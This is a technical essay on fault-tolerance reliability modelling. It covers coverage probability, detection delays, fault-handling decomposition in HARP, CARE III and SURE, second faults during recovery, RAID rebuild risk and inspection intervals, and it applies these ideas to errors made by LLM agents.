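The weakest assumption behind E[r(D)] is that the detection delay is independent of the time left for repair. The errors that take longest to detect can also be the ones that do damage fastest. An agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message immediately and has harmed nothing. If it deletes the wrong folder with a valid command, it may get no error message, and the files may be unrecoverable.

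When D and W are correlated, P(D < W) is still the right definition, but r(t) must be the chance of repair at age t *among errors that the system detects at that age*. Suppose the delay is 2 or 8 minutes and the window is 5 or 15 minutes, with each value equally common, so that the mean delay is 5 minutes and the mean window is 10 minutes regardless of the correlation. If the delay and window are independent, a quarter of errors have a delay of 8 and a window of 5, and the system detects these too late to repair them, so c = 0.75. If the errors with the longer delay always have the shorter window, c drops to 0.5. If they always have the longer window, c is 1.

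We can't tell from an ordinary log which case applies, because it records only the event that came first for each error. To find out, someone would have to let some errors run on after detection and record when their windows closed. It is more practical to sort errors into kinds within which independence is plausible, calculate c for each kind, and average the results, weighted by how common each kind is. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes such a division between syntactic and semantic errors. The software that executes an agent's tool calls catches syntactic errors, such as a malformed call, but semantic errors, in which a well-formed call does the wrong thing, run silently. The paper's model gives each kind its own recovery rate.

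Comparing agents by average coverage can mislead, because coverage is a probability per error and can fall even when an agent improves. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 70 are visible, with c = 0.95, and 30 are silent, with c = 0.3. Overall coverage is 0.755, and the system fails to recover from 24.5 errors on average. If a better agent makes half as many visible errors and the same number of silent ones, the system fails to recover from only about 22.8, but overall coverage drops to 0.65.

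Some errors are never detected at all. Let u be their share, and let the rest have exponential delays and windows. Then

c = (1 − u) d/(d + w)

Faster detection cannot raise c above 1 − u. Arlat and colleagues show the same limit by plotting coverage as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has handled a fault within time t. The curve rises and then levels off below 1.

Whether it is better to shorten the detection delay or reduce the undetected share, u, depends on the parameter values. With u = 0.1 and the earlier rates, coverage is 0.6. Halving the mean delay raises it to 0.72, while halving u raises it to only 0.633. If the mean delay is already 0.1 minutes, halving u helps more, raising coverage from 0.891 to 0.941, while halving the delay raises it to only 0.896. Arlat and colleagues found the second case in a model of paired computers for French railway signalling.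 The share of faults never covered had the greatest effect because handling a fault took so little time compared with the interval between faults.

### Counting in steps

For an agent, the race proceeds in steps. Suppose that in each step after an error the agent first has a chance to detect it, with probability a. If it doesn't, lock-in follows with probability b. If neither happens, the next step begins from the same position, so the chance of recovery is again c:

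c = a + (1 − a)(1 − b)c

Solving for c gives

c = a / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b))

The denominator is the probability that the race ends in a given step, and c is the share of those endings in which detection comes first. When a and b are both small, c is close to a/(a + b), the counterpart of d/(d + w).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the mean delay is 5 steps and the mean window is 10 steps, but c is 0.714, compared with 0.667 in continuous time. The difference arises because detection and lock-in can fall in the same step, whereas they cannot coincide in continuous time. The formula counts these ties as detections. If ties counted as lock-in, c would be 0.643. Putting detection first is natural for an agent that reads the result of each action before taking another, while putting lock-in first is closer to the behavior of an agent that sends a batch of commands before reading any output.

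*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar chain, in which each step can introduce an error, recover from one or turn it into a failure. With the paper's illustrative values, an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on the recovery probability.

A constant a is convenient but doubtful. In the agent runs that *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined, the interval from the start of an error to its recognition clustered around one step, while the interval from recognition to recovery was more spread out. The second interval belongs in D as well. The clustering suggests a detection probability that is high at first and drops for the errors that get past the first look. To see the effect, let a be 0.6 in the first step and 0.05 in every later one, with b still 0.1:

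c = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × [0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9)] = 0.724

The mean delay is now 9 steps, nearly twice as long as before, but coverage is slightly higher than the 0.714 for a constant a of 0.2. Ranking two agents by their mean detection delay could therefore put the one with lower coverage first.

### Putting the result back into a Markov chain

Once an analyst has calculated c, it can replace the fixed number in an ordinary Markov chain. Whether the chain then gives the right answer can be tested on a small system. It runs without errors for 1,000 minutes on average, and then an error begins. If the system detects the error in time, it repairs it immediately and starts again. Otherwise it fails. If m is the mean duration of the race, each cycle takes 1,000 + m minutes on average, and the expected number of cycles is 1/(1 − c). Hence

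mean time to failure = (1,000 + m)/(1 − c)

For the exponential delay with mean 5 minutes and the exponential window with mean 10 minutes, m is 3.3 minutes and the mean time to failure is about 3,010 minutes. For the constant delay of 5 minutes, m is 3.9 minutes and the mean time to failure is about 2,550 minutes.

A semi-Markov model is the natural way to represent the constant delay, but a plain Markov chain with the right c and m gives exactly the same 2,550 minutes. In a semi-Markov model, the mean time to failure, the probability of each final outcome and the long-run availability depend only on the transition probabilities and the mean time spent in each state. The shape of the delay distribution therefore affects these results only through c and m. Replacing the semi-Markov model with a Markov chain fails if later events depend on how long the race lasted, for example if a longer race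 leaves more to repair.

Real recovery times are seldom exponential. Butler and Johnson report measurements that show this for computers that remove their own faulty processors. They suggest using exponential times during design, when the true distribution is unknown, and observed times when validating the finished system. *Fault-Tolerant System Availability and Rewards Model with Validation* (2019), from Nokia, describes recovery and repair times that span several orders of magnitude. It uses a semi-Markov model to predict long-run availability and reports checking the model against outage data from a large system.

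Over a fixed mission the chain is only approximate, because it usually treats fault handling as instantaneous. Trivedi and Geist compared it with a complete model of a two-unit system and found that the models agree in the limit where faults occur much more slowly than they are handled. Wu gives a condition for ignoring recovery times in the flight control system described earlier. With a mean recovery time of 0.001 hours, the uncovered share of first faults must be much larger than about 3 in 10 million. The share was 8 in 1,000, so the chain was safe to use.

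Keeping the old c is unsafe once the detector changes. Suppose an engineer halves the mean detection delay in the small system from 5 minutes to 2.5. Coverage rises to 0.8, m falls to 2 minutes, and the mean time to failure rises from 3,010 to 5,010 minutes. If the engineer updates m but leaves c at 0.667, the model gives a mean time to failure of about 3,006 minutes. Faster detection then looks very slightly harmful, because its only effect in the model is to shorten each cycle. Calculating c from d and w within the model avoids this error.

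Changing how the system responds to a detected error can also make c out of date. Dugan and Trivedi compared removing the affected component at once with first attempting recovery in case the fault was temporary. Attempting recovery saves good components, but a fault that is still there can produce another error, which may escape detection. They found that attempting recovery first could make the system less reliable unless error detection was nearly perfect.

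## Modelling fault arrival and fault handling separately

An analyst could avoid calculating c by adding fault handling to the Markov chain, with separate states for active, detected and isolated faults. But the chain soon becomes too large to solve. A fault can be at any stage of handling in any configuration of working and failed units, so each configuration needs its own copy of the handling states. Geist, in *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling*, estimates that a sufficiently detailed model of life-critical electronics would have 100,000 to a million states. Bavuso describes a model of the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor, an aircraft computer with ten processors, ten memories and five buses. The model would have had about ten million states, but simplifying assumptions cut it to 865.

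The chain is also stiff, meaning that some of its time constants are very short compared with the period it covers. Units fail over thousands of hours, while fault handling takes seconds or less. The simplest numerical method moves forward in small time steps, and its errors grow without limit if a step is longer than about twice the mean handling time. If handling takes half a second on average, a ten-hour flight needs at least 36,000 steps, although the probabilities of failure hardly change from one minute to the next. *CARE III Final Report, Phase I, Volume I* (Stiffler, Bryant and Guccione, 1979) describes an earlier chain for the same multiprocessor that had only 146 states but took so much computing time that its users obtained results for just the first second of operation.

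Bobbio surveys methods that handle stiff equations better. These methods make small stiff chains manageable, but they don't reduce the number of states.

### Splitting the model by speed

The usual way to divide a large model is by subsystem, for example into processors and memories. Trivedi and Geist point out that this requires the subsystems to fail and recover independently, or nearly so. They describe an alternative, behavioural decomposition, which divides the model by speed. The slow part is the fault-occurrence model, which counts failed units. The fast part is the fault-handling model, which follows one fault from its start to its outcome. The procedure has three steps:

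1. Solve the fault-handling model alone, as if no other fault could occur, and read off the probability of each exit, that is, each way in which handling can end.
2. In the fault-occurrence model, replace each transition for a new fault with one branch per exit. The rate of a branch is the rate of the fault times the probability of the exit.
3. Solve the fault-occurrence model, which no longer contains any fast transitions.

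With 1,000 configurations and ten handling states, the combined chain could have 10,000 states, while the separate models have 1,010 in total. The split also confines non-exponential delays to the small fault-handling model. In a later paper, *Decomposition in Reliability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Trivedi and Geist (1983) call the common assumption of exponential times in every state "intolerable" for systems that have to be extremely reliable.

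HARP, the Hybrid Automated Reliability Predictor, is a program from Duke University and NASA that follows this procedure. Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1993), in *Advanced Fault Tree Applications Using HARP*, describe the exits of its fault-handling models:

- **Transient restoration:** the fault was temporary, and the system clears the error and keeps the unit.
- **Permanent coverage:** the system isolates the faulty unit and continues without it.
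- **Single-point failure:** the fault brings down the whole system.
- **Near-coincident fault:** a second fault arrives before handling reaches one of the other exits, with a probability that depends on how long handling takes.

Their first example is a memory that corrects single-bit errors, which make up 98 per cent of its faults and lead to transient restoration. The system detects 95 per cent of the remaining faults and recovers from 85 per cent of the ones it detects, by discarding the damaged part of the memory. The probability of permanent coverage is therefore 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.016, which leaves about 0.004 for single-point failure.

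In the processor example, where nine faults in ten are transient, the probabilities are 0.695 for transient restoration, 0.267 for permanent coverage and 0.038 for single-point failure. Coverage in the sense used so far is the sum of the first two, 0.962. A model that used only this sum and removed a processor after every covered fault would remove 962 processors per thousand faults instead of 267. Transient restoration returns the system to the state it was in before the fault, so the fault-occurrence model needs no transition for it. With three processors that each suffer faults at rate L, the system moves to two processors at rate 3L × 0.267 and fails at rate 3L × 0.038.

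Dugan and colleagues combine these models for a computer with three processors, two memories and one bus. For a ten-hour mission, they report a total failure probability of 45 in a million, more than three-quarters of it from single-point failures. This total does not agree with the rest of the example, because at the stated rate of 0.0001 faults per processor per hour, single-point failures in the processors alone should contribute about 113 in a million. The published results probably used other inputs, but single-point failure is the largest cause of failure with either set.

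### One pair of units solved both ways

A two-unit model is small enough to solve both with and without separating fault arrival from fault handling. Each unit fails at rate L = 0.0001 per hour. During fault handling, the system either recovers at rate r = 360 per hour (about ten seconds on average) or loses control at rate s = 3.6 per hour. The mission lasts ten hours, with no repair.

The fault-handling model has two competing exits, so

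c = r/(r + s) = 360/363.6 = 0.9901

This goes into the formula found earlier for two units, with q = 1 − exp(−Lt) = 0.0009995:

1 − R = q² + 2(1 − c) q(1 − q)

The first term is 1.00 in a million and the second is 19.77 in a million. The collapsed chain, in which handling takes no time, therefore gives a failure probability of 20.77 in a million, or 2.08 × 10⁻⁵.

The full chain has one more state, H, in which one unit has failed and the system is handling the fault but still working. Its equations are

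dp2/dt = −2L p2

dpH/dt = 2L p2 − (r + s + L) pH

dp1/dt = r pH − L p1

The L in the second equation allows for failure of the other unit during handling. Solving the first two gives

pH = [2L/(r + s − L)] × [exp(−2Lt) − exp(−(r + s + L)t)]

and p1 follows by one more integration. After ten hours the failure probability, 1 − p2 − pH − p1, is 20.766 in a million, compared with 20.771 for the collapsed chain. The collapsed result is too high by 0.026 per cent.

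The difference comes from systems that are still handling a fault at the end of the mission. If the handling is going to end in loss of control, the collapsed chain has already counted the system as failed, while the full chain still counts it as working. For this pair, the difference at any time is exactly

(1 − c) pH

When uncovered faults cause most failures, the relative error is roughly the mean handling time divided by the mission length. Here that is 9.9 seconds divided by ten hours, or about 0.03 per cent.

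Dividing both handling rates by a thousand, to 0.36 and 0.0036 per hour, does not change c, so the collapsed chain still gives 20.8 in a million. But handling now takes 2.75 hours on average, and the full chain gives 15.5 in a million, so the collapsed result is about a third too high.

### On the safe side of what?

Both results from the collapsed chain were too pessimistic, and this holds generally. McGough, Smotherman and Trivedi (1985), in *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage*, proved that treating fault handling as instantaneous gives a lower bound on the reliability of the complete model. In Geist's account of the theorem, the analyst removes a handling state and sends each incoming transition straight to the states that follow it, with the correct probabilities. This cannot lower the probability of having reached any absorbing state by a given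 time, because removing a delay makes everything after it happen sooner, including failure. The handling time need not be exponential or even short. Slow handling makes the estimate less accurate, but it is still a lower bound.

Analysts can also bound the error in advance. White (1991), in *An error bound for instantaneous coverage*, derived a bound for semi-Markov models of very reliable systems that reconfigure themselves. *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems* (1985) derives one for the method used in HARP and warns that inaccurate inputs, such as failure rates, cause separate errors.

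That warning matters because the lower bound applies to the complete model, which may be wrong about the real system. If the true coverage in the example were 0.98, the failure probability would be about 41 in a million, and no theorem about handling time would reveal the error. The bound also applies only to reliability. If service stops during handling, a crew repairs each failed unit promptly, and the pair has a fault every 5,000 hours, successful recoveries cause about 17 seconds of downtime a year. A chain with instantaneous handling counts this downtime as zero.

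A pessimistic model can also mislead a designer who is comparing two systems. To keep the multiprocessor's model down to 865 states, the NASA analysts assumed that any second fault during recovery would make the system fail, although the real machine could survive many double faults. In their results, adding two memory modules increased the probability of failure. Bavuso suggests that the assumption may have caused this, and expects extra redundancy to look better in a more realistic model. The 865-state model was suitable for showing that the computer met a requirement, but poorly suited to deciding how many memory modules it should have.

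Geist found a similar problem in HARP, which treated every interfering second fault as a system failure. One of his test systems has three processors and an unpowered spare. If the spare fails while powering up, the system can still fall back on a single processor. HARP had no exit for this outcome and counted it as a system failure, so its estimate of the failure probability was 11 per cent too high for a 100-hour mission. For a ten-hour mission, its estimate was 0.289 in a billion, ten times the exact value of 0.029 in a billion. The relative error is larger on the short mission because the spurious failure needs only one processor fault followed by a failed power-up, so its probability grows in proportion to time, while genuine failures need several faults and are much rarer on a short mission.

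Geist's extended version, XHARP, lets an interfering fault lead to any state the analyst chooses. It reduced the error at 100 hours to 0.0008 per cent without adding states, although it still treats handling as instantaneous. Nearly all of HARP's error in this example therefore came from restricting where an interfering fault could lead.

### What the programs assume

HARP lets users choose the fault-handling model. They can also describe fault occurrence with either a Markov chain or a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that cause the system to fail (Dugan, Trivedi and colleagues, 1986, *The hybrid automated reliability predictor*). Times to failure can follow an exponential distribution or a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise or fall with age.

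CARE III (Computer-Aided Reliability Estimation, version three), which Raytheon developed for NASA, has its own fault-handling model, for which the user supplies rates like those in the previous section. CARE III also takes account of the handling time. It groups together all the states in which the system has suffered one fault and is still working, then calculates how fast systems in the group are failing because of that fault. For the pair of units above, this rate is

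s pH/(pH + p1)

which is about 0.01 per hour after one hour and 0.001 per hour after ten. The rate falls because fewer and fewer of the systems in the group have a *recent* fault, and the older faults have already been handled.

This formula seems to require solving the full chain, which the method is meant to avoid. For a two-unit system, Trivedi and Geist instead solve the fault-handling model alone and average over the times at which the fault could have arrived, which gives exactly the same rate. With more units the calculation is only approximate, because it follows one faulty module instead of the whole system. They checked one case with a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour and a detection rate of 100 per hour, and the approximate and exact rates agreed to six decimal places.

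CARE III measures time from the start of the mission, so its method doesn't work if repair can reset a unit's age to zero. It also models at most two interacting faults and assumes that a third causes immediate failure. Trivedi and Geist list several other approximations in the program and recommend deriving bounds on the resulting errors.

With SURE, the Semi-Markov Unreliability Range Evaluator, the user instead enters the complete model, including the handling states. Slow transitions need only a rate, and fast ones need a probability, a mean and a standard deviation. SURE then calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching each failure state. The user does not have to choose a distribution for the recovery time, and the program does not have to solve stiff equations.

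To test whether the program calculated its bounds correctly, Dotson (1987), in *Validation of the SURE Program*, solved fifteen small models exactly. The bounds enclosed the exact answer in every case, but they tended to move apart when recovery was slow compared with the length of the mission or when faults arrived fast. In one model a fault competes with a recovery of fixed length over a ten-hour mission:

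| Fault rate per hour | Recovery time | Exact probability that the fault comes first | SURE's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 0.01 seconds | 3.000 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.995 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.000 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.02 | 36 seconds | 2.000 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.800 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.000 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.002 | 30 minutes | 9.995 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.924 × 10⁻⁴ to 10.000 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.0003 | 1 hour | 3.000 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 to 3.000 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the last case SURE also printed a warning that recovery was too slow. The upper bound stayed within about one per cent of the exact value throughout this model, so a user checking a safety requirement would lose little accuracy by using it. In another of Dotson's models, entering a fast transition as a slow one widened the bounds to the full range from 0 to 1. Describing the same transition by its mean and standard deviation narrowed them to between 0.884 and 0.900. A SURE user who gets wide bounds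 can see that recovery may be too slow for the length of the mission, or that a fast transition may have been entered as a slow one. The collapsed chain for the pair of units gave 20.8 in a million whether handling took ten seconds or nearly three hours, so its user could not tell from the result that handling had slowed.

### When the parts cannot be separated

If an error goes undetected for days until the next check of the stored data, the delay is too slow to count as fault handling. It belongs in the fault-occurrence model, as a state for "working with a latent error", with only the quick steps after detection left in the fault-handling model. The speeds of fault arrival and fault handling also differ less in an agent's run than in a flight. If handling an error takes ten steps and the run lasts 200, the rule above suggests that treating handling as instantaneous overstates the chance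 of failure by about five per cent. In a run of 50 steps, the overstatement would be nearer 20 per cent.

The two models can still be solved separately when fault handling depends on the state of the system. In Wu's flight control system, coverage fell from 0.99 with three interface units to 0.89 with two. The analyst can solve the fault-handling model once for each number of units and put a different c on each transition. This stops working when the outcome depends on something that the fault-occurrence model does not record, or that changes during handling. If two processors fail within seconds of each other and both need the same spare to recover, a model that follows one fault at a time cannot determine which processor gets it.

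The recovery hardware may itself be broken before the fault arrives. Amer and McCluskey (1987), in *Calculation of Coverage Parameter*, observe that reliability programs did not explicitly allow for this. They use a simple fault-tolerant system to show how to include such failures in CARE III's fault-handling model. Suppose, for example, that the pair of units above depends on a switch that fails unnoticed at 0.00001 per hour, and that a technician tests it every 1,000 hours. At a random moment, the switch has a 0.5 per cent chance of having failed. Average coverage drops from 0.990 to 0.985, and the average probability of failure on a ten-hour flight rises from about 21 to about 31 in a million.

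That average is adequate for a fleet of aircraft at different points between tests. For a single aircraft, the probability is about 21 in a million on the first flight after a test and about 40 in a million on the last flight before the next. To calculate the risk of a particular flight, the analyst has to add the switch's condition to the fault-occurrence model, because the switch deteriorates over thousands of hours, like the units it serves.

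## Allowing for a second fault during recovery

A system that could recover from either of two faults alone can fail if the second arrives while it is still handling the first. The probability of such a near-coincident fault depends on the vulnerability window, the period during which a second fault would defeat the system.

With three voting computers, the window lasts from the first fault until the system disconnects the faulty computer. If a second computer fails during that time, two wrong results can outvote the right one, or all three can disagree. The system can handle a later failure as a separate fault.

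### How long the window can be

Let n units each fail at rate L, and let t be the time the system takes to handle a fault. After the first failure, n − 1 units can still fail, so the chance that at least one of them does so within the window is

1 − exp(−(n − 1)Lt) ≈ (n − 1)Lt

The chance of a first fault in a mission of length T is about nLT. Near-coincident faults therefore add about

n(n − 1)L²Tt

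to the probability of system failure. If the handling time varies, t is its mean, provided that nearly all handling times are short compared with the time between faults.

For three computers with L = 0.0001 per hour and a ten-hour flight, the chance of a first fault is about 0.003. With a one-second window, the chance that one of the other two computers fails within it is 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the chance of both faults is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A one-minute window raises the chance of both to 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. Butler and Johnson give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight as a common requirement for flight-critical electronics. The longest window that meets this requirement is six seconds, and a one-minute window gives a probability ten times the limit.

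Even six seconds is too long if the target has to cover every cause of failure, because the chance of losing all three computers one after another is already almost 10⁻⁹. Adding a spare lowers that chance. Shooman (1991), in *Computer Aided Reliability, Availability, and Safety Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, analyses three computers with an unpowered spare, the same failure rate and flight time, and a fixed recovery time of 0.36 seconds. The probability of a second fault during the first recovery is 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹. Shooman approximates the chance of losing all four computers as 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ by multiplying four separate ten-hour probabilities. But the failures must follow one another within the same ten hours, and allowing for this order divides the figure by 24. Second faults during recovery then account for about 99 per cent of this system's failures.

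They matter this much only because the example has no uncovered single faults. If c is the coverage of a fault that occurs alone, the share of first faults that bring down the system is about

(1 − c) + (n − 1)Lt

With c = 0.99, single faults would cause the three computers to fail with a probability of about 30 in a million, about 180,000 times the contribution of the one-second window. The gap is also large in the results Dugan and colleagues report for a computer with three processors and two memories, where single-point failures contribute 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ and near-coincident faults 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An engineer whose system has a c of 0.99 should improve c first. The window becomes important in voting systems, where the vote masks nearly every first fault and the second fault causes the failure.

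Dugan and Trivedi also give methods for events that interfere with recovery at a fixed time, rather than at random as a second fault does. An example would be a deadline by which an aircraft must regain control.

### Which second faults are fatal

So far we have assumed that any second fault during recovery is fatal, which is reasonable for three identical computers. In a larger system, many second faults do no harm. Dugan and colleagues call two faults critically coupled if the second, arriving while the system is handling the first, causes immediate failure. The modeller has to decide which pairs of faults are critically coupled. HARP, whose user's guide is *HiRel*, offers three settings: a second fault in any component is fatal, only a second fault in a component of the same type is fatal, or the user lists the components that can interfere with each recovery.

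The order of the two faults can matter. In the example from Dugan and colleagues, the system fails if a processor fails during recovery from a memory fault, but not if a memory fails during recovery from a processor fault. We can apply this to a system with three processors and three memories, each failing at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, on a ten-hour flight with a two-second recovery window. We also assume that a second fault of the same type during recovery is always fatal.

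| Second faults counted as fatal | Fatal ordered pairs | Added probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any component | 30 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Same type only | 12 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Listed set, which is correct here | 21 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the designer has allotted 10⁻⁹ to near-coincident faults, the same-type setting passes a design that should fail, because it leaves out the nine pairs in which a processor fails during a memory's recovery. The any-component setting is conservative, but it can greatly overstate the probability of failure. Shooman gives an example with two processors and two memories, ignoring the timing of faults. Only two of the six possible pairs of failures stop this system. If each unit has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system fails with a probability of about 200 in a million, and counting every pair as fatal raises this to about 590.

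A listed set of interfering components is the most accurate choice if the list is right. Suppose three processors monitor one another in a ring: the first watches the second, the second watches the third, and the third watches the first. A fault in the first processor interferes with the recovery of the second but not with that of the third. The modeller has to know which component carries out each recovery, and an omission from the list makes the result too optimistic without any warning.

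Stiffler and colleagues describe the reliability model for SIFT, an aircraft computer whose processors vote in groups of three to five. The model has a fixed detection delay and counts a second processor fault during that delay as system failure. It does the same for a second bus fault that occurs while the system is handling the first. The chance of a second processor fault during the delay falls as the system loses processors, because fewer remain to fail. The processor rule is pessimistic when the two faulty processors are in different groups, or in the same group of five, where the other three can outvote them.

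But the SIFT model also excludes temporary faults that overlap with any other fault. If nine faults in ten are temporary, as in the processor example from Dugan and colleagues, and all faults take equally long to handle, only one overlapping pair in a hundred consists of two permanent faults. The model would then leave out the other 99, some of which could presumably defeat a vote.

In a system divided into many clusters, the effect of a second fault depends on where it falls. With twelve computers in four clusters of three, it falls in the same cluster as the first only 2 times in 11, so treating every second fault as fatal overstates the risk more than fivefold if the clusters are separate. Suri, Hugue and Walter report in *Reliability Modeling of Large Fault-Tolerant Systems* that accounting for how simultaneous faults are distributed among clusters makes reliability estimates for large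 systems more accurate.

### A second disk fails during a rebuild

Disk arrays have much longer windows. When a drive fails, the array has to reconstruct its contents on a replacement, which takes hours. An array with N data drives and one check drive can reconstruct any one drive from the others, but it loses data if a second drive fails before the rebuild is complete. For a failure rate L per drive and a repair rate m, Mann, Anderson and Rychlik (2012), in *On the Reliability of RAID Systems*, derive the mean time to data loss:

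(m + (2N + 1)L) / (N(N + 1)L²)

With N = 1 this is the repaired pair with perfect coverage. Since m is normally far larger than L, the result is close to the classical formula

m / (N(N + 1)L²)

which is the square of a drive's mean life, divided by N(N + 1) times the mean repair time. It follows directly from the vulnerability window. First failures occur at rate (N + 1)L, and each has a chance of about NL/m of being followed by a second before the repair is finished. Multiplying the two gives the rate of data loss.

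Mann and colleagues assume a mean drive life of ten years and a mean repair time of six hours. With seven data drives and one check drive, the mean time to data loss is about 2,600 years. If repair takes a day, the mean time falls to about 650 years. Such numbers are easy to misread, so Mann and colleagues prefer the probability of losing data while the array is in use. With six-hour repairs, this is about 0.2 per cent over five years, so an operator with a thousand of these arrays should expect to lose data on about two of them.

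A second check drive lets the array survive a second failure during the rebuild. Data is then lost only if two more drives fail after the first, before repair, so the mean time to data loss rises to about 4.2 million years. Mann and colleagues find that each further check drive reduces the probability of loss by roughly a constant factor, while adding a data drive increases it only slightly.

They also analyze a model that leaves the window out by assuming that the rebuild takes a fixed time and no drive can fail during it. The mean time to data loss then rises without limit as the rebuild gets *slower*, because the array spends more of its time in a state where no drive can fail. They call this model unrealistic and then present one in which drives can fail during the rebuild. Even that model omits unreadable sectors, which can make a rebuild fail when no second drive has failed.

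### When the first fault makes the second more likely

All these calculations assume that faults are independent, so a working unit is no more likely to fail after its neighbour's fault than before it. If the failure rate inside the window is instead k times the normal rate, near-coincident faults add about

n(n − 1)kL²Tt

so the increase has the same effect as making the window k times as long. The three computers with a one-second window miss the target of 10⁻⁹ if k is greater than 6. At k = 60 they are no safer than independent computers with a one-minute window.

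A shared environment can raise k without changing the average failure rate. Suppose the three computers share a cabinet whose cooling works poorly for 1 per cent of the time, in spells much longer than the window, and each computer fails at 50 times its average rate during these spells. Half of all faults occur in these spells. After a first fault there is an even chance that the cabinet is overheating, so the expected failure rate of the other two computers is about 25 times the average. The contribution of the one-second window rises from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁹. But an engineer who estimated L from several years of each computer's fault records would still get 0.0001 per hour, and would pass the design after using that number in the model.

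The more computers a system has, the more its calculated reliability depends on faults being independent. Five voting computers fail only if three have faults within one window. If faults are independent, even a one-minute window adds less than 10⁻¹³ to the probability of failure for the same flight. The overheating spells would multiply that figure by about 1,250, compared with 25 for three computers. The five would still be well within the target, but by a much smaller margin than if faults were independent.

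Some common causes disable two units at the same instant, so faster recovery does not help. If one first fault in 10,000 is a power surge that also destroys a second computer, the flight's failure probability rises by 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 1,800 times the contribution of independent faults in a one-second window. Separate power supplies might reduce this risk.

Recovery can put extra load on the surviving units. A rebuild reads the remaining drives from end to end, and when a server fails, the others take over its work. The extra work may wear out or overheat a part. It may also use a broken part that had been idle, so that a dormant fault produces an error when the system is least able to tolerate one. In the array with a one-day repair, if drives failed at ten times the normal rate during repair, the mean time to data loss would fall from about 650 years to 67. Butler and Johnson point out that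 a standard fault tree cannot represent failure rates that depend on the state of the system. A Markov chain can, if it has a separate state for recovery with its own, higher failure rate. If the load stays high after recovery, the later states need the higher rate as well.

The recovery procedure can also cause the second fault. Mann and colleagues consider a technician who replaces the wrong drive, leaving the array with one failed drive and one damaged drive. If this happens in 1 per cent of repairs, the mean time to data loss for an array with one check drive and a six-hour repair falls from about 2,600 years to 120. Halving the repair time raises it only to 122 years, because the technician's mistakes now cause nearly all the losses and faster repairs don't make those mistakes less frequent. With two check drives, the mean falls from 4.2 million years to about 10,000, which is still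 far longer than with one check drive and perfect repair. If the people servicing an array make mistakes, adding a check drive or labelling the failed drive more clearly prevents more data loss than a faster rebuild.

Faults in language-model agents are far from independent, because a wrong step stays in the model's input and makes the next step far more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent normally has a 1 per cent chance of a fault at each step and needs five steps to repair an error. If faults were independent, the chance of at least one more fault during the repair would be about 5 per cent. If the first error raises the chance to 30 per cent per step until the repair is complete, the chance of at least one more fault during the repair is 83 per cent.

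## Finding hidden errors and setting the inspection interval

Most of the faults considered so far produce a visible sign, such as a drive that stops responding or a computer whose result disagrees with the other two. An unreadable spot on a disk gives no sign until something tries to read it, which may take years for an archived file. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* notes that latent errors accumulate if a system discovers damage only when a user asks for the data. The paper recommends checking for damage while there is still a good copy to repair from. Checking takes time and money, so the system's operators have to decide how often to do it.

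### How long an error stays hidden

Suppose errors begin at a constant rate L and nothing reveals them except an inspection every T hours, which finds and repairs any error. At time t after an inspection, the unit is in error with probability 1 − exp(−Lt). Integrating this from 0 to T gives the mean undetected time per interval:

T − (1 − exp(−LT))/L

When LT is small, this is close to LT²/2. Dividing by T gives the fraction of time spent in error:

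LT/2

If errors occur at rate L and inspections are a time T apart, the chance of an error between inspections is about LT. On average the error begins halfway through the interval, so the system spends about LT/2 of its time with a hidden error. With L = 0.0001 per hour and an inspection every 1,000 hours, this approximation gives 5 per cent, and the exact fraction is 4.84 per cent.

The fraction is also the chance that the unit is in error at a random moment, for example when another part fails and the system needs the unit. The 0.5 per cent for the untested recovery switch was calculated this way.

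The inspections should be evenly spaced. If a technician came at random times but still every 1,000 hours on average, the fraction would rise to LT/(1 + LT), or 9.1 per cent. Long gaps between visits cover more time than short ones, so an error is more likely to begin in a long gap.

### The square-root rule

Let each inspection cost k and each hour in error cost h. The mean cost per hour is

k/T + hLT/2

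Setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives k/T² = hL/2, so the best interval is

T = sqrt(2k/(Lh))

With L = 0.0001 per hour, an inspection cost of $50 and a loss of $1 per hour in error, the best interval is 1,000 hours. Inspections and errors then each cost 5 cents per hour. Minimising the cost without the approximation gives 1,035 hours. If errors became four times as frequent, the best interval would be half as long.

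The inspection interval doesn't have to be precise. An interval twice or half the best one raises the total cost by only 25 per cent, and an engineer would have to misjudge L by a factor of four to be that far off. This tolerance is useful because the rate of hidden errors is hard to measure.

The cost h is often harder to determine than L. An error in a spare unit causes no loss until the main unit fails. If the main unit fails at rate m and the resulting loss is D, h is mD. If an error becomes irreparable at rate w and each irreparable error causes a loss of J, h is approximately Jw, as long as T is much shorter than the mean recovery window. The same reasoning, with steps in place of hours, can help decide how often to check an agent's work.

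Inspection is not always worthwhile. Without it, an error eventually occurs and costs h for every hour that follows. Each inspection can postpone this cost by at most 1/L hours on average, so it saves at most h/L on average, which is $10,000 in the example. If an inspection costs more than that (k > h/L), the cheapest policy is never to inspect.

### When inspection does damage

A technician who tests a backup pump may leave a valve closed. Let p be the chance that an inspection introduces an error. If the next inspection finds each such error, it lasts for one interval, and these errors add about p to the fraction of time in error. This holds for any interval, because inspecting half as often introduces half as many errors but leaves each in place for twice as long. The best interval therefore hardly changes. With p = 0.01, the fraction in the example rises from about 5 to about 6 per cent,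 and no schedule can bring it below 1 per cent.

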